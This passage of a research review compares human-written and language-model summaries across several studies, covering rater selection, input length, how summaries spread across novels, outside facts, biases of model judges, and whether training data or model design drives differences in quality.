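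The table also partly supports the other side. Going from a one-sentence request to a list of claims cut the human win rate for informativeness from 0.75 to 0.66, about a third of the lead over an even split. With 120 sources, some of that drop could be chance, but the human win rate for faithfulness also fell. Liu and colleagues did not test the two methods together, and they acknowledge that models that refine a summary repeatedly, or that can look things up, might do better.

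Prompting a model to reason step by step also differs from using a model trained to reason before it answers. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) reports that prompts asking for reasoning helped only in some set-ups. GPT-5, which reasons internally, had the best faithfulness scores whether or not the prompt included examples. If internal reasoning counted toward the 1,024-token limit in the 2026 study, the models would have had little room for it.

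The limit could also have cut some summaries short. It allows roughly 750 words in English and fewer in many other languages, while the EU's official summaries aim for 500 to 700 words. The instructions included no target length, so the models could not adjust their summaries to fit the limit. Under the rating guidelines, raters were to score truncated summaries on whatever content was there.

But the limit probably does not explain most of the human lead. The model summaries were longer relative to the source than the human ones on all five datasets, but still scored lower for informativeness. More space would help a summary that was cut off partway through, but not one with the wrong details.

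### How the raters were chosen

Before the main study, one expert with a doctorate in the relevant field rated the summaries of 20 sources from each dataset. Candidate raters then scored the same summaries, and Liu and colleagues admitted only those whose scores correlated at 0.65 or higher with the expert's on all four qualities. Of 787 candidates, 167 passed. During the study, they excluded the ratings of anyone whose scores correlated below 0.60 with the other raters' scores.

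Selecting raters by their agreement with an expert makes sense for faithfulness, because checking claims against a long legal text is tedious, and a rater who disagrees with the expert about which claims are true has probably not read carefully. It is harder to justify for informativeness or the overall ranking, where two careful readers can disagree about what matters. An expert who likes dense, detailed summaries would admit raters with the same taste.

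Zhang and colleagues' raters had consistent individual tastes, so keeping only those who agreed with one expert might have turned the tie in that study into a clear win for whichever side the expert preferred. For the same reason, the high agreement among Liu and colleagues' raters doesn't show that readers in general would agree.

This doesn't make the result wrong, but it narrows the claim: people write better summaries by the standards of five experts and those who agree with them. A lawyer or scientist may well care more about an expert's judgement than the average reader's. Ratings from the 620 rejected candidates would help to show how much narrower the claim is.

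### Longer sources

If people are better at finding what matters, their advantage should grow with the length of the source. Liu and colleagues tested this by dividing the scientific papers into three equal groups by length. Model judges, not people, supplied the scores for this test:

| Length of paper | Informativeness | Faithfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | +0.18 | +0.26 | −0.03 |
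| Middle third | +0.29 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| Longest third | +0.54 | +0.57 | +0.13 |

The human lead in informativeness tripled between the shortest and longest papers, and the models lost their small advantage in coherence. This may be because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long input. Huang and colleagues similarly found that older models given ten news articles drew mostly on the first and last. GPT-4's summaries covered only 37% of the differing answers in the articles, although raters judged about 96% of its sentences faithful.

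Another explanation is that the human articles came from the papers' authors or institutions. A summariser has more chances to pick the wrong result from a long paper, but the paper's author already knows which result matters. The test would be more convincing with human writers who had never seen the papers.

Length also does not predict the differences between datasets. The novel extracts run from about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens, while the scientific papers average fewer than 8,000. Yet the fresh human summaries led on informativeness by almost the same amount, 0.45 points for novels and 0.43 for science. The largest lead, 0.51, was on EU law. The kind of text and what its readers need to know also seem to matter.

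### Which parts of a novel models summarise

The ratings show that model summaries of novels left out more of what raters considered important, but they don't show which parts of the story were missing. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) examines this by comparing Wikipedia plot summaries of 150 out-of-copyright English novels, which average about 147,000 tokens, with new summaries by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote some summaries with the full text in its prompt and others with only the title and author.

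Hicke and colleagues then used another model to match each sentence of a summary to the chapters it describes. On four novels that two experts had matched by hand, this model scored 80 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches. Its matches are accurate enough to show broad patterns, though individual ones may be wrong.

The Wikipedia summaries spread their sentences fairly evenly over the novels, with slightly more on the beginning, middle and end. Most of the models' summaries concentrated on the ending. On a scale from 0 at the start of the book to 1 at the end, the average position was 0.54 for the human summaries and 0.57 for both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is a difference of about one chapter in a novel of 32 chapters, the average in this collection. The average understates GPT-5.4's focus on the ending, because its summaries have a clear spike in sentences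 about the last part of the book.

Giving the models the full text made this worse. Summaries written from the title alone had an average position of 0.53, while those written from the full text averaged 0.56 or 0.57. But the full text did reduce the share of chapters that the summaries skipped, from 42% to 27%.

Not every model followed the pattern. Llama 4 Scout put more weight on the first half, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave extra space to both the beginning and the end. The largest models covered about as much of each book as people did. GPT-5.4 skipped 17% of the chapters and Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 24%, compared with 22% for the Wikipedia summaries. The smallest models skipped more than 40%.

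To look for a cause, Hicke and colleagues examined the attention weights of a small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. These weights control how much each earlier token affects the next one. For each summary sentence, they checked whether the chapter with the most weight was one that the sentence describes. It was for 86% to 95% of sentences about *Carmilla*, which has 17 chapters, depending on the prompt, but for only 25% to 33% of those about *Rookwood*, which has 51. This fits the idea that models have trouble locating the relevant chapters in long books, but the test covered only four novels and one small model.

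Nobody rated the quality of these summaries, so the study does not show that the human ones were better. Some readers may want more about the ending, since it resolves the plot. Many editors also work on Wikipedia's summaries and may add what earlier versions left out, so one person writing alone might cover a novel less evenly.

### A comparison with a newer model

Developers have released stronger models since these tests. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (October 2026), Kumar used versions of DeepSeek V4 from July and August 2026 to write daily reports on five disasters from Twitter posts. Kumar compared these with reports by the UN and other humanitarian organisations, using a checklist of 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, food supplies and funding. Language models marked each item as present, partly present or absent.

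The best set of DeepSeek reports on Cyclone Idai, which struck in 2019, scored close to the professional reports on this measure. One judge gave the DeepSeek reports 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three judges scored the professional reports higher.

They were much further apart on numbers. Across the three disasters with the most material, the DeepSeek reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. Most of the missing figures were not in the posts either. A program that searched the posts for matching numbers found 14% to 20% of the official figures. Even that was too high, since only four of the 25 matches Kumar checked by hand referred to the same thing. The professionals could draw on official data that DeepSeek never received, so their lead on figures mostly reflects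 access to information rather than skill at summarising.

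## Why the studies reach opposite results

Zhang and colleagues found that a model matched freelance writers, Pu and colleagues found that models beat the human-written summaries in standard datasets, and Liu and colleagues found that people still write better summaries. All three results could be correct, because the studies used different human writers and asked raters different questions. Researchers also disagree about whether a summary may include facts from outside the source, and some use models as judges.

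### Who writes the human summaries

The weakest human summaries are the highlights that news sites publish with their articles. *References Matter* compared the CNN/DailyMail highlights with ten summaries of each article that crowd workers wrote to clear guidelines. On measures of word overlap, the models' summaries were closer to the crowd workers' than the highlights were in all but one comparison, even though most of the models dated from 2017 to 2019. BLEURT, a program trained to compare meaning, ranked the highlights higher, above nearly all the older models but below the four recent ones.

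Better human-written reference summaries can also change what an automatic score measures. ROUGE-L correlated negatively with faithfulness on XSum, but the correlation became much more positive when Zhang and colleagues used the freelancers' summaries as references.

Specialists should be harder to beat than freelancers. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, asked ten headache specialists to write 200 to 300 words each on a clinical question, with references. The specialists had an average of 22 years' medical experience. Three models answered the same ten questions using a program that searched PubMed, a database of medical research, and gave them the abstracts of relevant papers. Each specialist then judged the four summaries for five of the other questions, without knowing who or what had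 written them. The scores are averages out of 10:

| Summaries | Correctness | Completeness | Conciseness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 9.14 | 8.86 | 9.52 | 8.14 |
| Sonnet (a Claude model) | 9.12 | 8.40 | 9.52 | 7.34 |
| GPT-4o | 8.16 | 8.26 | 8.76 | 6.60 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8.56 | 7.86 | 8.48 | 6.12 |

The specialists scored significantly higher than GPT-4o on all four qualities, but not significantly higher than Sonnet on any. The gap with Sonnet in usefulness was close to significant, as a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the two were equally useful. The raters also chose the specialist's summary as their favourite in 26 of the 50 comparisons, about twice as often as expected from random picks.

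This comparison tested finding and selecting papers as well as summarising them. The models worked from abstracts, while the specialists could draw on full papers and their own practice. The raters also correctly identified the specialist's summary 64% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, so some may have favoured what they took to be a colleague's work.

The studies suggest that human summaries compare better with models' when the writers have more expertise or time. News highlights were rated below model summaries, those by freelancers with about 15 minutes per article were rated about the same, and those by specialists or writers with two hours were rated as good or better. But the models, texts and raters also differed between studies, so the pattern is only suggestive. A cleaner test would have freelancers and specialists summarise the same texts, give some of each group little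 time and others plenty, and have the same raters judge all the summaries.

### How much people differ from one another

Most datasets supply one human summary per text, so they don't show how different another person's would have been. For *Benchmarking Abstractive Summarisation* (2025), Touileb, Mikhailov and colleagues hired three Norwegians with backgrounds in journalism or media studies to summarise the same 63 news articles. Each summary had to be a bulleted list of at most 700 characters that covered who, what, where, when and why the story mattered. The writers did not discuss the content with one another.

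Their summaries averaged 99 to 106 tokens, but one writer averaged 5.8 sentences and another 4.4. The writers also chose different content. One short article reports that Norwegians' consumption of fruit and vegetables has risen by over 20% in ten years while Norwegian production has fallen by 10%. It ends with the agriculture minister calling on shops to work better with Norwegian producers and on farmers to grow what customers want.

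The first writer kept all of this and copied much of the wording. The second left out the minister and opened with a new sentence contrasting what Norwegians buy with what their farmers grow. The third kept the minister's advice but omitted the name, and wrote that Norwegian *exports* had fallen, although the article mentions only production. This looks like a mistake, and it remained when another of the writers translated the summary into Norway's other written standard.

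Suppose a model summarised the same article accurately but left out the minister. Its summary would rank below the first writer's for a rater who cares about the politics, but above the third writer's for one who checks facts carefully. With only one human summary per article, the result depends partly on which writer the researchers hired.

The writers said sports and disaster stories were easy to summarise, while interviews, reviews and opinion pieces were hard because a summary might present someone's opinion as fact. Differences between writers may therefore matter more on these harder articles than on the short news reports that many studies use.

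*References Matter* measured how much human summaries of the same text vary, using three datasets with several human summaries per text. When the researchers scored each summary against the others of the same text, ROUGE-L averaged only 0.25 to 0.29. Even careful human writers score low on this measure, so a low ROUGE-L score doesn't necessarily mean that a summary is poor.

The choice of reference summary can also change which model looks best. For 48 texts with five human summaries each, the researchers repeatedly picked one summary per text at random as the reference and ranked four models by ROUGE-L. The average tau between rankings was 0.35, so two rankings typically agreed on about four of the six pairs of models. Some rankings were exact opposites. With only four models, small changes in score can reverse a ranking. Rankings were much more stable on a dataset of headline-length summaries.

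People's summaries of the same text still have something in common. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared short summaries of scientific papers by researchers and by models. Two researchers' summaries of the same paper had a ROUGE-1 score of only 0.27, but the models' summaries scored even lower against the researchers'. *References Matter* found that different models' summaries were much more alike than different people's.

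Researchers who report how often a model beats one human summary should also report how often one person's summary beats another's. If a model wins 40% of its comparisons with people, and a typical freelancer also wins 40% against the same people, the model is within the normal human range.

### One overall preference or separate scores

Suppose raters score a human summary 0.4 points higher than a model's for informativeness, and the model's 0.2 points higher for coherence. Which is better overall depends on how much a reader cares about each. If a reader gives coherence a weight of w and informativeness the rest, the human summary's overall lead is:

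0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.2 × w = 0.4 − 0.6w

The lead is zero when w, the weight on coherence, is two thirds. A reader who weights the two qualities equally prefers the human summary by 0.1 points, while one who gives coherence 80% of the weight prefers the model's by 0.08. If 60 out of 100 readers use equal weights and the other 40 give coherence 80%, the human win rate is 0.60, even though all 100 agree on the scores.

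Applying the same formula to Liu and colleagues' freshly written summaries gives a less even result. On those five datasets, people led in informativeness by 0.39 to 0.51 points, while the average model led in coherence by only 0.05 to 0.09. A reader would have to give coherence between 81% and 91% of the weight to prefer the average model, even ignoring faithfulness, where people also led. A smaller weight might be enough to prefer GPT or Claude, which had larger leads in coherence in the main study. Still, a preference for coherence alone probably can't explain why these results differ from the tie Zhang and colleagues found.

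Raters seem to weight qualities unevenly. *Measuring What Matters Beyond Text* (2026) tried to use scores for separate qualities to predict raters' overall judgements of summaries that combine text and images. When every quality had the same weight, the combined score had a tau of only 0.041 with the overall judgements, so it barely predicted which summaries raters preferred. The weights may be quite different for text-only summaries.

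Separate scores have their own problem because raters may not judge each quality independently. *WIDAR* (2022) reports a tau of 0.53 between raters' scores for coherence and relevance, compared with 0.25 between coherence and faithfulness. One explanation is that repetition hurts both coherence and relevance, because it breaks up the text and takes space from other points. In a pilot study by Zhang and colleagues, raters could not separate coherence or relevance from their overall preference, so the final comparison asked only about overall preference and informativeness. Liu and colleagues told their raters not to let one score influence another, but raters may not be able to follow that instruction.

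A single overall verdict does not always favour models, although Liu and colleagues' argument about fluency might suggest that it would. Lozano and colleagues' specialists scored human and Sonnet summaries nearly the same for correctness and conciseness, yet they preferred the human summary more often than all three models' summaries combined. In their comments, they praised three things that the separate scores captured little of: details such as drug doses, the way a summary combined several papers, and signs of clinical experience.

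Researchers can also tell raters which qualities should count most. Touileb and colleagues told their raters to put relevance first, then faithfulness, then fluency, and the raters preferred the human summary in 138 of 146 comparisons. But these instructions probably affected the result less than the choice of models, which had 7 to 13 billion parameters and often failed at the basic task. Some summaries repeated the prompt, stopped mid-sentence or gave nearly the same sentence more than ten times.

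Better models seem to do much better in Norwegian. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by the media company Schibsted on 51 news articles, each summarised by a professional journalist, GPT-4 and a Norwegian model trained to follow instructions. It calls the results preliminary but concludes that the Norwegian model's summaries can meet professional journalistic standards. This conclusion deserves some caution because it comes from the model's own developers.

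A study could test how much the question matters by having half the raters rank the summaries before scoring the separate qualities, and the other half score first. If the human summaries had a smaller lead among raters who ranked before scoring, that would suggest that scoring first had helped the human summaries in Liu and colleagues' study.

### Facts from outside the source

Suppose a paper reports a drug's effect on LDL cholesterol but never explains what LDL is, and a science writer summarises it as "The drug cut levels of LDL, a type of cholesterol that can clog arteries, by 30%." A fact-checking program might split this sentence into two claims, one about the drug and one about arteries. If the program can check the claims only against the paper, it finds support for one and gives the sentence 0.5. If it can also search the web, it finds support for both and gives 1.0.

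A model that writes "The drug cut LDL cholesterol by 30%" scores 1.0 under either rule, although its sentence is less helpful to a lay reader. If the science writer had instead falsely added that the drug was already on sale, the sentence would score 0.5 under both rules. Checking only against the source therefore gives useful background and invented claims the same score.

Liu and colleagues tested how much this matters by rerunning their four fact-checking programs without web search. The scores are roughly the share of a summary's claims that the source supports:

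| Source | Human summaries | Average of five models | Human lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 0.843 | 0.780 | +0.063 |
| Lay science | 0.689 | 0.741 | −0.052 |
| Several news articles | 0.816 | 0.751 | +0.065 |
| Conference talks | 0.798 | 0.734 | +0.064 |
| EU law | 0.850 | 0.787 | +0.063 |

Only the science result reversed, with all five models scoring above the human articles. When the programs could search the web again, the human articles scored higher again. Liu and colleagues give no exact figure, but they say the human score rose to about the level of the other four datasets. They conclude that the science writers had mostly added accurate background information.

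Some of that recovery may be circular. The human articles had appeared on a news website, so a search for one of their claims could bring up the article itself or a copy. The program would then count the claim as supported, even if the only evidence was the article being tested. Liu and colleagues do not mention excluding the articles or their copies.

The table also shows that the choice of rule doesn't explain most of the human lead in this study, since people stayed ahead on four datasets under the stricter rule. The choice of rule doesn't fully explain Pu and colleagues' result either, because GPT-4's texts had fewer errors than the human ones even when outside content was left out of the counts.

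Liu and colleagues argue that people usually add outside content to give context, whereas models more often make it up. They don't report how much of each side's outside content was true, so their test doesn't establish this directly. For four of the five datasets, the prompt also barred the models from adding anything from outside the source, while the original human writers had worked under other rules. Only the science prompt invited some background, such as short definitions and everyday analogies. On all five datasets, raters could accept well-known facts from outside the source.

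Many users, however, want nothing beyond the source. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract needs to know its terms, not the terms such contracts usually have. Someone reading meeting minutes will assume that everything in them came up at the meeting. Even a true addition can mislead these readers, because they will attribute it to the source. It also takes longer to check, because the reader has to search the source before looking elsewhere.

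In Touileb and colleagues' study, the rules for writers conflicted with the rules for raters. The writers had to look up extra information for some articles that contained too little, but the raters had to check that everything in a summary followed from the article.

Whether a summary should add true information from outside the source depends on what the summary is for, so no experiment can set one rule for every use. But researchers could give writers, models and raters the same rule, and report separate counts of claims that come from the source, true additions and false claims. A reader who wants background could then accept the true additions, while a lawyer could count them as errors.

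### Models as judges

*Blind to the Human Touch* asked nine fairly small models, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, to choose between a human summary and a model's. It used 562 texts from CNN/DailyMail and WikiSum, a collection of how-to articles. To stop length from affecting the choice, it included only human summaries of 95 to 105 words and asked the models for summaries of about 100 words.

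Judges can also favour whichever summary comes first or last, so each judge saw every pair in both orders. The researchers counted a preference if the judge chose the same summary both times, and a tie if its choice changed with the order. They then measured how many words and short phrases the two summaries shared, using an average of ROUGE and BLEU, a similar measure from machine translation.

The judges rarely chose the human summary. For all but one of them, the preference for the model's summary grew stronger as the two summaries became less alike, even when the model had only 1 billion parameters. When the summaries were very similar, the judges' choices depended more on the order in which they were shown. Smaller judges tended to pick the first summary, and larger ones the second.

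These results fit a bias towards the way models write, but they do not prove that the judges were wrong, because poor human summaries could also produce some of the pattern. A highlight that shares few words with a model's summary may contain facts missing from the article or leave out the main point, and a fair judge would then choose the model's summary too. Raters in other studies have also preferred model summaries to CNN/DailyMail highlights, but nobody asked people to rate the same pairs that these judges saw.

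Liu and colleagues' judges instead ranked the human summaries above each model's 70% to 95% of the time, slightly more often than the human raters did. These judges were much larger models than those in *Blind to the Human Touch*. They also had to score four qualities under written guidelines before ranking six summaries, while the judges in *Blind to the Human Touch* only had to name the better of two. The human texts differed between the studies as well, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the judges.

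When Liu and colleagues put back each model's scores for its own summaries, the human lead over every model shrank on informativeness and faithfulness. On coherence and conciseness, three small human leads became model leads:

| Model and quality | Human lead without the model's own scores | Human lead with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, coherence | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| GPT, conciseness | +0.09 | −0.01 |
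| Gemini, coherence | +0.06 | −0.02 |

GPT was only one of five judges, so to move the average in the table by 0.15 points, it had to rate the coherence of its own summaries about 0.75 points more favourably than the other four judges did. By the same calculation, Claude rated its own summaries about 1.15 points more favourably on faithfulness, where the human lead over Claude fell from 0.49 to 0.26. Part of these differences could come from a judge scoring all summaries leniently, not just its own.

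Even without these scores, the judges may share a preference for model-written text, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In their study, this bias would have hurt the human summaries, which won anyway. The bias is a more serious concern in studies where the judges favoured the models.

It is also unclear which qualities model judges assess best. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 automatic measures and model judges with human ratings of over 1,500 summaries. The model judges agreed with people much better than ROUGE did, especially on linguistic quality. If that is typical, they are most reliable on linguistic quality, where models already do well. But the model judges in Liu and colleagues' study agreed with human raters best on informativeness (average tau 0.75), followed by coherence (0.73), faithfulness (0.71) and conciseness (0.66).

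Researchers could separate bias from good judgement by having people rate the pairs from *Blind to the Human Touch* without knowing which summaries were human. If people also preferred the models' summaries when the two summaries in a pair had little in common, the LLM judges were probably right about those pairs. If people were evenly split, the judges' preference for the models' summaries would be much stronger evidence of bias.

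## The case that training data matters more than model family

On one view, model families score differently mostly because they were trained on different data, and very little because of their design. If so, models of similar size from different families should write summaries of similar quality after the same training, and anyone choosing one to fine-tune could decide mainly on price and speed.

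Experiments with summaries partly support this view. The stronger evidence, including the best explanation of why it might be true, comes from other tasks.

### The same five examples

Zhang and colleagues gave large models from five developers the same kind of prompt, with five example summaries. Raters scored the results:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Relevance, CNN/DailyMail | Coherence, CNN/DailyMail | Faithfulness, XSum |
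|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-LM | 52 | 4.33 | 3.88 | 0.70 |
| Cohere XL | 52.4 | 4.48 | 3.42 | 0.63 |
| GLM (Tsinghua University) | 130 | 4.24 | 3.69 | 0.74 |
| OPT (Meta) | 175 | 4.33 | 3.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 | 4.34 | 3.95 | 0.69 |

The five models were only 0.24 points apart on relevance, although Anthropic's had instruction tuning and the others did not. Size made more difference than developer, as the GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored 3.85, which was 0.49 below the largest one. The models differed more on coherence, where GPT-3 scored 0.53 higher than Cohere's model.

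OpenAI's models were the only ones that Zhang and colleagues tested without examples, so the families may already have been this close before they shared any examples.

The effect of the data is clearer on XSum, whose reference summaries are mostly unfaithful. All five OpenAI models that were scored both with and without examples were less faithful with them. BRIO and Pegasus, two systems fine-tuned on the XSum training set, were less faithful still, at 0.58 and 0.57. These two had learned the most from the references and came closest to their level of faithfulness.

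BRIO and Pegasus also scored almost the same on CNN/DailyMail, with 4.40 and 4.38 for relevance. However, BRIO is a method for training an existing summariser further, and on XSum it may have started from Pegasus itself, so this is not a clear case of the same data making two families equal.

### Fine-tuning on the same summaries

A better test is to fine-tune models from several families on the same summaries. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025) did this with 15 open-weight models in *An Empirical Study of Many-to-Many Summarization with Large Language Models*. The task was to write a summary in one of six languages, often a different one from the document's. The 19,530 training examples included news, encyclopedia articles, how-to guides, dialogue and technical writing.

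The table shows the eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored relevance from 1 to 5:

| Model | ROUGE-1 before | ROUGE-1 after | Relevance before | Relevance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.182 | 0.355 | 4.39 | 4.65 |
| Llama 3 | 0.195 | 0.362 | 4.48 | 4.68 |
| Vicuna | 0.223 | 0.356 | 4.45 | 4.62 |
| Vicuna (longer input) | 0.228 | 0.362 | 4.37 | 4.60 |
| Baichuan 2 | 0.208 | 0.350 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
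| Qwen | 0.218 | 0.348 | 4.33 | 4.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.219 | 0.352 | 4.32 | 4.50 |
| InternLM2 | 0.185 | 0.357 | 4.28 | 4.52 |

Fine-tuning raised every model's ROUGE-1 score by at least 0.13 and narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 0.046 to 0.014. InternLM2 rose from second-worst to third-best, and the older Qwen model fell to last.

Vicuna is a Llama model trained further on conversations shared by users, so it differs from Llama in its later training rather than its design. Before fine-tuning, the standard Vicuna led Llama 2 by 0.041, almost as much as the whole spread in the table, but afterwards it led by only 0.001. Much of the apparent difference between models therefore came from how well their earlier training had prepared them for the task.

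The relevance scores support this account less well. Fine-tuning raised them by about 0.2 on average, but the gap between the best and worst model went from 0.20 to 0.23. The gaps in coherence and conciseness, which GPT-4o also scored, hardly changed either.

One explanation is that ROUGE gives higher scores to summaries that match the reference's length and wording. Before fine-tuning, the models wrote long summaries and averaged about 3.2 for conciseness. The average rose to 4.4 as they learned to write short ones. The models may have converged on a common style without becoming equally good at choosing what to include. However, a gap of 0.2 on a five-point scale is small, and GPT-4o's scores are imprecise.

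Size had a clearer effect after fine-tuning than before. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model scored only 0.002 higher on ROUGE-1 than the smaller one before fine-tuning, but 0.026 higher afterwards. Across the seven pairs of models that differed mainly in size, the larger model scored 0.018 higher on average after fine-tuning, more than the whole spread between families in the table.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned two much smaller models on the same examples: mBART-50, an older multilingual model, and PISCES, which is mBART with extra pretraining for this kind of summarisation. PISCES scored 0.308 and mBART 0.274. They have the same number of parameters, so the extra pretraining probably explains the difference. Even with the same training examples, neither came close to the large models, partly because the smaller models can read only about 1,000 tokens of a document.

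The models also learned faults from the shared examples. Human evaluators checked 100 summaries each from the 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. After fine-tuning, the share containing events that the document did not support rose from 17% to 23% for Llama 2 and from 12% to 17% for Vicuna. Wang and colleagues suspect that the people who wrote the training summaries added background information, and that the models learned to add information too.

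### Smaller comparisons

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, avoided faulty references by using summaries that models had written. GPT-4o marked any unsupported passages, and the researchers fine-tuned four models on the summaries without any. GPT-4o then scored the faithfulness of their summaries of chat conversations from 1 to 5:

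| Model | Parameters (billions) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 | 4.035 |
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 | 4.170 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 | 4.528 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 4.581 |

The two larger models differ by 0.053, whereas the two Llama models differ by 0.546, so size matters much more than family here. But fine-tuning may not explain why OLMo and Llama are so similar, since GPT-4o found unsupported passages in about 30% of each model's summaries of these conversations before the models were fine-tuned.

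The researchers then used the unfaithful summaries as examples of what to avoid. In one version, they worked out how training on them changed a model's parameters, and moved the parameters in the opposite direction. This raised OLMo's score by 0.205 and Llama's by 0.179, both more than three times the original gap between the two models.

*Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025) compared models of different families and sizes after the same training on Icelandic legal texts and summaries. GPT-SW3, with 1.3 billion parameters, had a ROUGE-L score of 0.180, and Llama 2, with 7 billion, had 0.187. The scores are very close for models so different in size, but both are low, and ROUGE may not be sensitive enough to show a difference in quality.

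Fine-tuning does not always make model families perform more alike. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) tested models on writing the document a hospital produces when a patient leaves. Before fine-tuning, Mistral beat Llama on most measures. Fine-tuning improved Mistral slightly and made Llama worse on most measures, but Llama's lead on an automatic check of factual consistency grew from 1.25% to 2.63%.

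This result is weaker evidence against the case for data than it might seem. Fine-tuning barely changed either model, raising ROUGE-1 by 0.74% for Mistral and lowering it by 0.17% for Llama, so it had little chance to make them equal. The study attributes the small changes partly to limits on the length of the models' input and output. Still, the result shows that giving two models the same examples is not enough to make them perform equally if they learn little from those examples.

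### How much the choice of examples matters

If data matters more than family, changing a single model's training data should have a large effect. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) tested this in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. They asked how much a model's performance improves if its pretraining data includes the test later used to evaluate it.

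They divided CNN/DailyMail and two other summarisation datasets into equal parts and trained copies of the model in different ways. Every copy in the table except the last had the same fine-tuning on ordinary training examples. The scores are for CNN/DailyMail:

| Training | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.272 |
| Extra pretraining on the test articles and their references, then fine-tuning | 0.298 |
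| Extra pretraining on other articles and references from the dataset, then fine-tuning | 0.298 |
| Fine-tuning directly on the test articles and references | 0.336 |

Extra pretraining on the test itself helped no more than extra pretraining on similar material, so the model seems to have gained from practising the task rather than from remembering particular answers. The gain of 0.026 is nearly twice the spread among Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, though the two studies used different texts.

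This matters for comparisons between commercial models, since Liu and colleagues think that many were pretrained on CNN/DailyMail. A model pretrained on more articles paired with summaries could score higher without being better designed, even if none of those articles are in the test. However, GPT-2 Large is small by current standards. Larger models memorise more, so having seen the test itself may help them more than it helped GPT-2 Large.

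Fine-tuning may require only a modest number of examples. *Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) fine-tuned several models on artificial documents to write summaries that cite evidence from the source. Quality generally peaked after about 1,000 to 3,000 examples, and the training narrowed the gap with the more powerful GPT-4o Mini. Larger models adapted to the same data more easily than small ones.

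Even the form of the training text can matter. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) fine-tuned two models to explain biomedical papers to lay readers, using either whole papers or only the abstracts. Training on abstracts gave both models better overall scores on each of two datasets, and took less than a quarter of the time on average. An earlier study found full papers better on several measures, so the advantage of abstracts may not be general.

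### Why pretraining data could matter more than design

Fine-tuning studies do not change how the models were pretrained. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) instead trained models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. They analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training.

Their measure was loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and 0.1 gives 2.30, so a lower loss is better.

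Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to test questions about science, common sense and other subjects. For models that share a training set-up, the two are related by a curve:

L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^k + E_y

Here L_x is the loss on general text and L_y is the loss on the test. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model trained on that pretraining data could reach on each. K and k control the shape of the curve, and the researchers fitted both to 200 to 800 checkpoints for each set-up.

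Suppose K is 2, k is 0.5, E_x is 2 and E_y is 3. A model with a loss of 3 on general text has a test loss of 2 × 1 + 3, or 5. If more training lowered its loss on general text to 2.25, its test loss would fall to 2 × 0.5 + 3, or 4, which is another point on the same curve.

The researchers then looked for changes that would produce a new curve. Changing the pretraining data did so every time. Even removing duplicate documents from one dataset shifted the curve slightly. Changing the model's size, the length of text it processed at once or most training settings had almost no effect. Changing the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually had only a small effect.

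Changing the design also made little difference. Llama and Mamba followed nearly the same curve when trained on the same data. Llama is a transformer, like most language models, so each token can draw directly on every earlier one, whereas Mamba carries forward a running summary of the text so far.

This is why equal training loss implies nearly equal test loss. If the data fixes K, k, E_x and E_y, then L_x is the only term in the formula that can differ between two models, so two models with the same L_x must have the same L_y, whatever their designs.

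A direct comparison shows how closely this holds. Each model in the table had about 420 million parameters and had trained on about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, C4 of more general web pages, and The Pile of text from many sources, here without copyrighted material:

| Pretraining data | General text: Mamba | General text: Llama | Test: Mamba | Test: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
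| FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.58 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | 3.41 | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 | 3.61 | 3.58 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu and the one trained on C4 have the same average loss on general text, 3.58, but their test losses differ by 0.74. Replacing Llama with Mamba changes the test loss by at most 0.16. That largest difference is between the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, and most of it comes from one set of easy science questions. These two models had the same loss on new text from FineWeb-Edu, so models that match on new text from their pretraining dataset have only approximately equal test losses.

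No dataset was best on every test. FineWeb-Edu gave by far the lowest loss on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, while C4 was better on two tests of common sense. The best dataset for each test was the same for both designs. None of the tests involved summaries, so the results don't show which pretraining data would make the best summariser.

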